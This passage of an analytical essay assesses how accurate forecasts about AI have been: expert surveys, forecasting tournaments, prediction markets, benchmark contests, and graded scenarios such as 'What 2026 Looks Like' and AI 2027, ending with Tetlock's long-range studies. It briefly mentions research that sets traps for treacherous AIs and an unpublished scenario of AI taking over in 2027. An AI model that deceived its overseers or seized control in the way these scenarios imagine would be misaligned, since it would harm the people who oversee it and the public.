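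"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the second threshold is much easier to reach. The separate percentages are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be over 85%. They aren't independent, so the combined chance is lower, but panelists who rate each risk separately never have to say whether they believe the total. Anonymous rounds can reduce pressure to conform, but they don't check whether the estimates are consistent with one another.

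The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested the effect of argument more directly. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers forecast events up to 2100. Participants worked alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters or experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Since nobody could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, they also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would forecast.

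| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Anything causes human extinction | 1% | 6% |

In the first two rows, the experts are AI specialists. IDM gives the tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI as "near 3 per cent", but that figure is the specialists' estimate. The superforecasters' estimate was about eight times lower.

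After months of debate, the two groups were still far apart, likely in part because they started from different kinds of evidence. Many superforecasters started from base rates, such as how rarely a new technology has killed a large share of humanity, while many AI specialists started from how an AI with its own goals might behave. Neither kind of argument gives much reason to abandon the other. The groups also had reasons to distrust each other, since each could attribute the other's forecasts to its social circle. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

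The prizes can't have helped much with questions about the distant future, because someone paid for predicting the other group's answer has to understand that group but has no reason to agree with it.

The institute followed up with *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks on the subject. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The two groups looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer, but even the best would have closed only a small part of the gap. They expected fairly similar things in the near future but disagreed about what would follow, so more years of ordinary news may not settle the disagreement.

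Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions about AI have since resolved, and progress was much faster than either group had expected. Three were about the best score AI would reach by mid-2025 on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI first achieved a gold-medal score there in July 2025.

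| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though their answers were still too low. The four results amount to only one or two tests, since the same advance in language models lay behind them all. Across all the questions that had resolved by then, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. People with high estimates of extinction risk were not noticeably better or worse at the short-term questions, so the results give little help in choosing between 0.38% and 3%.

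### Points and money

People in a prediction market trade shares that pay out if an event happens. A price of 30 cents for a share that pays $1 suggests a probability of roughly 30%, and anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can profit by buying. Metaculus instead awards points for accuracy and publishes a combined forecast. Sarma and colleagues at RAND say such platforms react to news faster than annual surveys and are well calibrated on well-specified, short-term questions.

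Traders have much less incentive to correct a wrong price when the market takes ten years to settle. Suppose a share in "AGI by 2036" trades at 10 cents, and a well-informed person knows the true chance is 2%. Betting against it costs 90 cents and pays $1 with 98% probability, an expected gain of about 9%. That is attractive if the market settles next year, but over ten years it comes to less than 1% a year. The informed person would do better with a savings account, so the price stays wrong. Markets can reduce this problem by paying interest on traders' stakes, but traders still have to wait to learn whether they were right.

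Few people trade on distant questions because a bet ties up their money for years, so one wealthy person can move the price. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone with a stake in an AI company may have a motive to do so, since a market price that implies AGI is near might be worth more to the company than the bet costs. A points system ties up no money, but forecasters still get no score on a question about the 2030s until then. In the meantime, copying the existing median is easy and respectable, so a question with 1,700 forecasters is less informative than it looks.

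Metaculus' median forecasts for AGI moved much earlier and then wavered. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. Elsewhere they say it went from 50 years away to five years away as of 2025, which would be about 2030. The 2030 and 2033 figures could differ because they come from different dates or different questions, since the site has several about AGI. On the easier question, about "weakly general" AI, the median moved later, from April 2027 in August 2025 to September 2027 in 2026. The passing of time alone could explain that delay.

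Movement in both directions is a good sign in one respect, because if a forecast always moved earlier, forecasters could predict the next change and should already have included it. The AI Impacts date for HLMI has moved earlier in each of the last three surveys. Three moves are weak evidence of a pattern, and the first was only a year, but a respondent who had noticed them in 2023 would have had some reason to give an earlier date than the group as a whole.

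### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so they build up a track record faster than people do. ForecastBench, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with people on questions about events that haven't happened yet. In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better), and the best language model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The models' scores had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute extrapolated that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In the Metaculus Cup of summer 2025, a forecasting system from the British company Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants, most of them human.

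These contests mostly involve events within weeks or months, where a system can gain a lot by reading the news thoroughly and updating promptly. Language models seem to have much less to add on the long-term future of AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question about extinction or similar disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than human experts gave.

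According to the paper, the models probably didn't reach such close agreement independently, because their training data includes published polls of experts and their developers made choices that affect such answers. The median in the 2024 AI Impacts survey was also 10%. Asking 241 models may therefore be more like asking the same researchers again than consulting 241 new forecasters.

### Knowing AI or knowing how to forecast

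AI researchers know which problems no one has managed to solve and which methods are starting to work, and some of them see results before publication. That may be why the specialists in the 2022 tournament were less surprised by the benchmark scores. But Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". The 69-year gap between two nearly equivalent questions suggests that many of them aren't used to turning what they know into consistent probabilities. Many also work on a narrow part of the field, which gives them no special knowledge of chip supply, regulation or how quickly companies adopt new tools.

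In the 2026 panel, by contrast, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for AGI and for METR's eight-hour milestone, and their faster forecast for METR's time horizons has been more accurate so far. Superforecasters had also changed their view of AI's importance about twice as much as experts since the previous summer. One interpretation is that they relied too heavily on slow past progress in 2022 and then updated, as good forecasters should, when the evidence went against them. However, the panel's experts include economists and policy researchers, so these results don't show that superforecasters predict AI progress better than the people who build it.

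Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in 2022 and again in 2026, so neither group's benchmark forecasts deserve much trust, and averaging the two couldn't have corrected the error. A forecaster who uses their medians for a benchmark over the next year or two should probably choose an earlier date than either group gives. It is much less clear that the LEAP date for AGI should also be earlier, because AI could keep beating forecasts of test scores and still take decades to outperform professionals in every occupation.

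## How have earlier predictions about AI turned out?

Recent forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, but the most famous predictions in the history of AI were too optimistic, some by decades.

### The founders' dates

In a 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon said the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He and his co-author, Allen Newell, expected such machines to handle the full range of human problems in the "visible future", according to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). They also made predictions with deadlines. *Overly optimistic AI claims* lists two of these, that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.

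IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A year earlier, a program had proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. Simon and Newell had predicted that a computer would both discover and prove a theorem, but people had posed this problem, so the program did only the second part. Even if that counts, both events took about four times as long as they had expected.

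Predictions of general ability did worse. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, and more than sixty years later they still aren't. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", which meant by roughly the 1990s. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

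People repeat these quotations because the predictions failed and the speakers were famous, so the quotations are a poor guide to what most researchers believed. Muehlhauser (2016) examined the common view that AI has gone through repeated periods of hype. He placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and found that few experts after that talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

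### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a sample of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and 15 of them had already passed.

Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. This gives some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, which is soon enough to attract funding but too distant to embarrass forecasters who are wrong. Only 12 of 55 predictors chose a date within five years of their own expected death, so there was little evidence for another popular theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying.

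AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* finds weak evidence that people favour dates about 20 years ahead, and little evidence that a bias causes this. Almost two-thirds of the predictions fell outside that window. The failure of a 1970 prediction that AI was twenty years away doesn't show that the same prediction made in 2010 was wrong. AI Impacts also thinks that public predictions are somewhat more optimistic than the views of people who don't publish predictions, probably by less than a decade.

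The paper's best-known result, which the RAND review repeats, was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. That comparison rests on a spreadsheet error, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains and both authors accept. The column they used to identify experts actually recorded how each person had reached the prediction. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others therefore appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong's corrected breakdown shows clear differences:

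| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. They also don't show which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates hadn't arrived by 2012. The 15 failures don't show this either, because only predictions for years before 2012 could have failed by then, which leaves out everyone who expected a long wait.

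In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded from case studies that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement.

### Kurzweil's two grades

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made enough dated predictions for his accuracy to be measured individually. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and rated 127 of them, or 86%, entirely or essentially correct. Armstrong then recruited volunteers to judge the book's predictions for 2009, and they rated fewer than half true or weakly true. Volunteers later rated more than half of its predictions for 2019 plainly false.

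Kurzweil could have arrived at 86% honestly. A prediction that people will use some device can be counted as correct once the device is on sale, or only once many people own one. People who grade their own predictions usually remember meaning the version that came true. Even the volunteers' score isn't bad for predictions made ten years ahead, many of them about products that barely existed in 1999. But it doesn't support the 86% claim, and his predictions for the later date were less accurate.

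### Two benchmark contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest in which experienced forecasters competed for prize money. They predicted the best scores that AI would reach on several benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. The results after one year were:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
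| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The best score on MATH was about 7% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to rise by six points, but it rose by 43, to about 50%. They hadn't expected a score that high until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that forecast surprisingly optimistic. But on another benchmark, which tests how well image classifiers cope with deliberate tampering, progress was slower than they had predicted.

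Predictions in a survey by the AI Digest, a newsletter about AI, were more accurate. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Around the start of 2025, the 421 participants made predictions for the end of that year. Many were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The last column below shows the rise they expected as a percentage of the actual rise, so 100% would be a perfect forecast.

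| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Expected rise ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
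| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 40% |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | about 900% |

The participants predicted scores on two benchmarks almost exactly, but were too low on two others and too high on one. By comparison, Steinhardt's forecasters had predicted a first-year rise on MATH only 13% as large as the actual one. The people who overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified had sensible reasons, since AI companies were working hard to raise them and benchmark scores often climb quickly once they start to move.

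Part of the error on revenue came from an outdated figure for OpenAI. The survey gave the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, when it was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which from the correct starting point would have given about $22 billion, still well short of $30.4 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings and dropped a fourth category, persuasion. The Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 50% every time would have scored. Three forecasts are too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill, but they did underestimate how much AI could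 help someone without training make a weapon.

Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the next year's scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Accuracy on those scores therefore didn't show whose forecast for the 2030s was better.

### Grading "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The piece describes each year from 2022 to 2026, though he said he expected the real world to diverge from it quickly. Astral Codex Ten later wrote "He got it all right", but listed exceptions.

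*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) is a more careful outside check of 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. It rated 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. The share rated fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the ratings, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, who soon afterward published *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

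Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo himself. These are some of its main claims, with verdicts based on both reviews:

| Claim | Year in the essay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and revenue repays it within about a year | 2023 | Broadly right |
| The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 2024 | Right |
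| Nobody trains a substantially bigger model | 2024 | Disputed |
| Excitement fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | 2024 | Wrong |
| Many new factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong |
| America and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| AI propaganda spreads and the internet splits into ideological territories | 2024–2026 | Mostly wrong |
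| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | 2025 | Roughly right, but it happened in 2022 |
| Letting models run for longer matters more than making them bigger | 2025 | Right |
| Researchers set traps for treacherous AIs and get confusing results | 2025 | Right |
| AI mostly writes a popular post on the forum LessWrong | 2025 | No known case |
| AI assistants become useful for serious work | 2026 | Right |
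| Assistants also play video games with their users | 2026 | Wrong |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | 2026 | Too low, since Kokotajlo says it is billions |

The most impressive correct predictions are about how the technology would develop. In 2021 Kokotajlo predicted models that write notes to themselves before answering, and systems in which several AIs check one another's work. But he wrongly expected companies to develop useful agents by training language models on games, when they mostly used mathematics, coding and web research. He told Collier that he should have done more rough calculations about the business side, because processing video is expensive and playing games with customers brings in little money.

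His predictions about society were weaker. He was wrong about propaganda, although he told Collier that its effect might be as large as he had predicted but hard to see. That defence would make the prediction almost impossible to refute. He also counts "no self-driving cars" as a correct prediction. That was reasonable for 2023, the year the essay gives, but Waymo has since carried paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities.

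"What 2026 Looks Like" predicted that there would be no substantially bigger models, and "substantially" is vague enough that graders could reach opposite verdicts. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* ranks this among the essay's most impressive predictions. Collier lists it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models in 2024, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

Nobody can grade Kokotajlo's unpublished draft for 2027, which had AI taking over the world that year. He has said that the trends behind the published chapters led to that outcome. The essay's good record covers only earlier years, for which it predicted nothing so drastic.

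### How the authors graded AI 2027

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027* predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast each of 15 quantities moved relative to the prediction, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation grew at about a third of the pace the scenario predicted. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI took six months and got there in October. OpenAI's revenue was higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

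The authors put the overall pace at about 65% of what was predicted, so the nine months from April to December contained about six months of the predicted progress. They grouped the 15 quantities into categories and then combined the categories, because seven of the quantities are about computing power and would otherwise dominate the result. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors chose the lowest of these figures, which counts in their favour, though a reader who cares most about computing power could defend the higher ones.

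Their grade for time horizons is harder to accept. Measured against the curve in their original graph, the 80% horizon advanced at 0.66 times the predicted pace. They said that graph contained an error, and against a corrected curve from the same model the pace was 1.04 times the prediction. The correction may well be right, but readers in April 2025 saw the first curve, and no outside grader would let forecasters replace a prediction after the results are in. The score for how much AI speeds up software research has a similar problem. It fell behind mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the early-2025 speed-up, which changed the starting point for measuring progress.

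Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were judged correct. As it predicted, agents were impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and slow to find a wide audience. The forecasters admitted that one passage, about how companies train models to follow written principles, was easy because it was already true when they published. They also admitted an error. The scenario placed rivals three to nine months behind, but the leading American companies were at most two months apart.

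One reader objected that the authors never said which company was in the lead. The same reader took the claim that companies would update models "frequently" to mean daily or weekly, and proposed grading it B or B minus. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, one of the authors replied that the scenario placed continual learning in early 2027, so its absence in 2025 shouldn't count against them. That's a fair answer, but the author had a stake in the grade. Another reader noticed that the scenario's website and a widely shared graph seemed to give different release dates for its fictional models. An independent grader would have had to settle such questions before grading the predictions.

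The group raised the grade to 70–90% in August 2026, and in November it judged that reality was ahead of the scenario on one measure. But no single figure describes how well the whole scenario has held up. The scenario had the leading company reaching $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026, and Anthropic reportedly passed $65 billion by July. But the corrected curve for time horizons reaches about three working weeks at 80% success by the end of 2026. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is 7 to 10 hours, it is about four doublings short, a gap that would take more than a year to close even at the recent pace.

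### Sceptics under the same rules

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor scored twelve predictions about 2025 by various people. Only one, by the sceptic Gary Marcus, was simply correct. He had predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the hard tasks on a list he had drawn up for a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

Nine of the others overestimated AI's progress. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human, and Dario Amodei said it would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. An enthusiast predicted that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. One of the few people to give a probability put a 60% chance on an OpenAI model solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems in 2025. No model did, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.36.

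Taylor's own prediction, that AI would keep failing at word puzzles people find easy, was too cautious. She wrote afterwards that she had underestimated the effect of reasoning models. The last of the twelve predictions, about a change in training methods, was partly right. Taylor calls her list a convenience sample and notes that people who make striking predictions about next year are more likely to expect impressive AI, so her results don't show that most forecasters expect too much of AI.

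Marcus deserves credit for naming a number and a date, but he gave no probability, and his claim was easier to get right than Musk's. Most dramatic things don't happen in any given year, so someone who always answers "no" to "Will AGI arrive this year?" will be wrong at most once. To tell whether a sceptic has insight or says "no" out of habit, a grader needs to know whether the sceptic was more confident in saying "no" to the things that took longest.

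Sceptics have also made some large errors in long-range predictions. In 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at the board game Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later. Hut's estimate was at least five times too long. Simon and Newell had made the opposite error about chess, which took four times as long as they predicted.

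A more recent cautious forecast has also failed. *Hurtling through 2026* gave an 80% chance that no general AI system would play Pokémon, or a similarly hard video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. In June, Anthropic's Fable model finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, and the author marked the prediction as falsified, giving it a Brier score of 0.64.

Other sceptical predictions will soon reach their deadlines. Marcus predicted that in 2026 home robots would be "all demo and very little product". Another writer on Taylor's list said that AI wouldn't substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. Neither prediction includes a numerical threshold, so the forecasters and their critics will probably disagree about whether it came true.

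### Which way each kind of claim misses

Forecasts of benchmark scores have more often been too low than too high. Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel underestimated progress. The exceptions come mostly from people who already expected AI to advance fast, as in the 2025 survey and *AI 2027*. Some of their forecasts were too high and others too low.

Even enthusiasts' revenue forecasts have been too low. Predicted arrival dates for human-level AI have so far mostly been too early, partly because those errors show up first. A prediction of AGI by 2025 can already have failed, but a prediction that AGI is fifty years away can't be shown to be too late until AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, many later dates will be proved wrong at once.

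Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider world have erred in both directions. Forecasters overestimated propaganda, new chip factories and public concern, and underestimated the number of people using chatbots. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models get more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect fast progress, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect slow progress. The revenue figures count against his claim about usefulness, since customers were paying for the models. But revenue can grow quickly while most jobs stay the same, so forecasters need to predict company sales and national employment separately.

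In these comparisons, different kinds of people forecast different kinds of claims. The people who underestimated scores on MATH were general forecasters, whereas those who forecast FrontierMath scores well were mostly young people working in AI. Nobody has had one large group forecast test scores, sales, social effects and arrival dates over the same years, so some of the difference in the direction of the errors may come from who was forecasting.

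### How a good record can mislead

Cold Takes describes a wide search for evidence on futurists' track records, which found mainly that they are hard to judge. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a prediction. The outside review of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay treated "The hype is building" as a claim about 2022 and scored it alongside an estimate of computing power. A writer can raise their score by adding enough such remarks, without knowing anything unusual.

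To account for this, the review also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Every claim it marked as wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so none of Kokotajlo's errors were on easy claims. He scored an average of 1.43 out of 2 for correctness, compared with 0.82 for Isaac Asimov in an earlier study. Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, so the scores are weak evidence of which of them was the better forecaster.

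People also tend to remember extreme cases. Suppose 1,000 people each make ten predictions, with an even chance of being right on each. About 11 of them will get at least nine right by luck, and journalists will later interview those 11. Kokotajlo's essay was more detailed than a set of coin tosses, and he was well known among AI researchers before the results came in, so luck is unlikely to explain all of its success. But people read the essay today because it did well, and most other forecasts from 2021 are forgotten. Kokotajlo told Collier that "sensible moderates" had kept getting AI wrong, and cited Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind who had expected AGI in the late 2020s. He acknowledged that Amodei and some others had been too optimistic, but called them a small minority. Taylor's list, in which optimists were wrong nine times, would leave a different impression. Neither Kokotajlo's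 examples nor Taylor's list is a random sample.

Even a fairly long list of claims leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 19 of 35 are right, the margin of error runs from about 38% to 71%, and that assumes the claims are independent, which forecasts about AI seldom are. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect the same general ability. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure), the five benchmarks would provide about as much information as one and a half independent ones.

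### What a fair record needs

A fair record includes every forecast the person made, with probabilities and resolution criteria published in advance. Someone else must grade the forecasts, preferably without knowing who made each one, and must keep in the record any that turned out to be vague or impossible to resolve. The 2025 survey came closest to this standard, since its organisers chose the questions and collected numerical answers before the results were known. However, the AI Futures Project helped analyse the survey, and OpenAI decided the answers to the questions about its own risk ratings.

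The record also needs something to compare the forecasts with. For probabilities, forecasters often use a *skill score*:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference Brier score)

A skill score compares a forecaster's accuracy with that of a reference, which might be a fixed 50%, a base rate or another forecaster's answers to the same questions. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the reference. For the three risk ratings in the 2025 survey, the median forecasts score −0.03 against a fixed 50%, slightly worse than the reference. For benchmark scores, extending the previous year's trend gives a better reference, because a forecaster who can't beat it has added nothing to what the graph already shows.

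Detailed scenarios are the hardest predictions to compare. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote that anyone who later criticized his errors should show an equally detailed and more accurate account that they had written that year. This is reasonable, but few people wrote such accounts. A critic in 2026 who thinks his essay was mostly common knowledge among AI researchers at the time therefore has almost nothing to compare it with.

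## Does accuracy over one or two years carry over to five or ten?

Most forecasts about AI in the 2030s can't be checked yet, so people who defend one often point to how well the same person or method predicted the last year or two. That record supports the long-term forecast only if the short-term predictions depended on the same knowledge.

Suppose two forecasters expect a trend to continue through 2027, but one thinks it will stop in 2029 and the other in 2036. If they give the same probabilities for 2027, their scores at the end of that year will be identical and give no reason to prefer either view of the 2030s. Similarly, accuracy in the 2025 survey didn't show whose date for HLMI was better.

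The record of forecasts about AI is too short to show how quickly accuracy falls as the time horizon grows. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was less accurate about 2024 than about 2022, but that comparison covers only one writer and a few dozen claims. Researchers have checked predictions about politics and technology over much longer periods.

### Tetlock's political experts

Between 1984 and 2003 the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. A typical question asked whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review by Luke Muehlhauser for a large charitable funder, gives the scores for shorter and longer forecasts. Converted into percentages, they are:

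| Forecasters | Years ahead | Average gap between probabilities and results | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1–2 | 15 points | 16% |
| Specialists | Usually 3–5 | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-specialists | 1–2 | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-specialists | Usually 3–5 | 14 points | 13% |

Tetlock later wrote that the accuracy of expert predictions "declined toward chance five years out". This claim had led Muehlhauser to expect a steeper fall than the data showed. The specialists' ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones fell by about a fifth, but it was weak to begin with. They also struggled to beat base rates on changes of leader or policy and on economic indicators. These results are evidence that political forecasting is weak over every time span Tetlock tested. They don't show that people who forecast well over short periods do badly five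 years out.

The results of Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project are slightly more encouraging. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at picking the more likely outcome. Superforecasters did substantially better, and were about as accurate then as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods. But most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, so it can't show how accurate forecasts are over a decade.

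### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked forecasters about events up to 25 years away, and the last of those deadlines passed in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers that 13 forecasters gave in 1988 and 34 gave in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about changes to national borders, including secession.

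The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate columns show the score for giving every country the same probability, equal to the frequency observed later, which nobody could have known at the time.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
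| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Scores get worse over longer horizons partly because more happens in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions harder for everyone. A skill score corrects for this by comparing forecasts with the base rate. The nuclear specialists' skill score was still about 0.5 at 25 years. On borders, specialists' skill score fell from about 0.33 at five years to 0.12 at 25, and they did no better than non-specialists.

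The nuclear specialists distinguished between countries rather than predicting danger everywhere. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country declared itself a nuclear power and 9% to the cases where it didn't. The other forecasters gave averages of 52% and 13%.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a nuclear bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas nobody has equally firm principles for predicting when a border will move. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea followed in 2006. The same difference helps explain why these results look better than Tetlock's earlier ones. He had mostly asked about elections, budgets and growth, which can change direction several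 times in a decade. For the 25-year study, he chose things that seldom change, to give forecasters a fair chance.

This is weaker evidence of very long-range skill than the title suggests. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons within about a year of the 1997 group's forecasts and North Korea within nine, so even that group's correct 25-year forecasts of a change came true inside a decade. The only change more than ten years after a forecast was North Korea's, 18 years after the 1988 group's forecasts. Forecasters also had to recognise which countries would stay without nuclear weapons for 25 years, but that was easy for a country such as Sweden. Four of the nine border changes came after the tenth year, and the error in border forecasts doubled between 10 and 25 years.

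The study contains some direct evidence that early accuracy carries over. The nuclear specialists were more accurate than the other forecasters at five years and still were at 25, and their error grew by 0.03 over that period while the others' grew by 0.05. But both groups' errors were about two and a half times as large at 25 years as at five, so in relative terms the specialists' accuracy did not hold up much better.

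Forecasters who give disasters low probabilities also score well over periods when no disaster happens. In 1997 nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened in those ten years, the specialists' Brier score for the 10- and 25-year questions would have been worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others. For rare catastrophes Tetlock and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score, which is −ln(p) when an event with forecast probability p happens. If the event happened, a forecaster who had given it a 1% chance would score 4.6, twice as bad as the 2.3 for a forecaster who had given it 10%. Their Brier scores would be much closer, at 0.98 and 0.81.

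### Kahn and Wiener's year 2000

Technology forecasts are more similar to AI forecasts than election forecasts are. In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight technologists and futurists to rate these forecasts on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". About 45% were accurate by Albright's standard, which Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains was an average rating of "Okay" or better.

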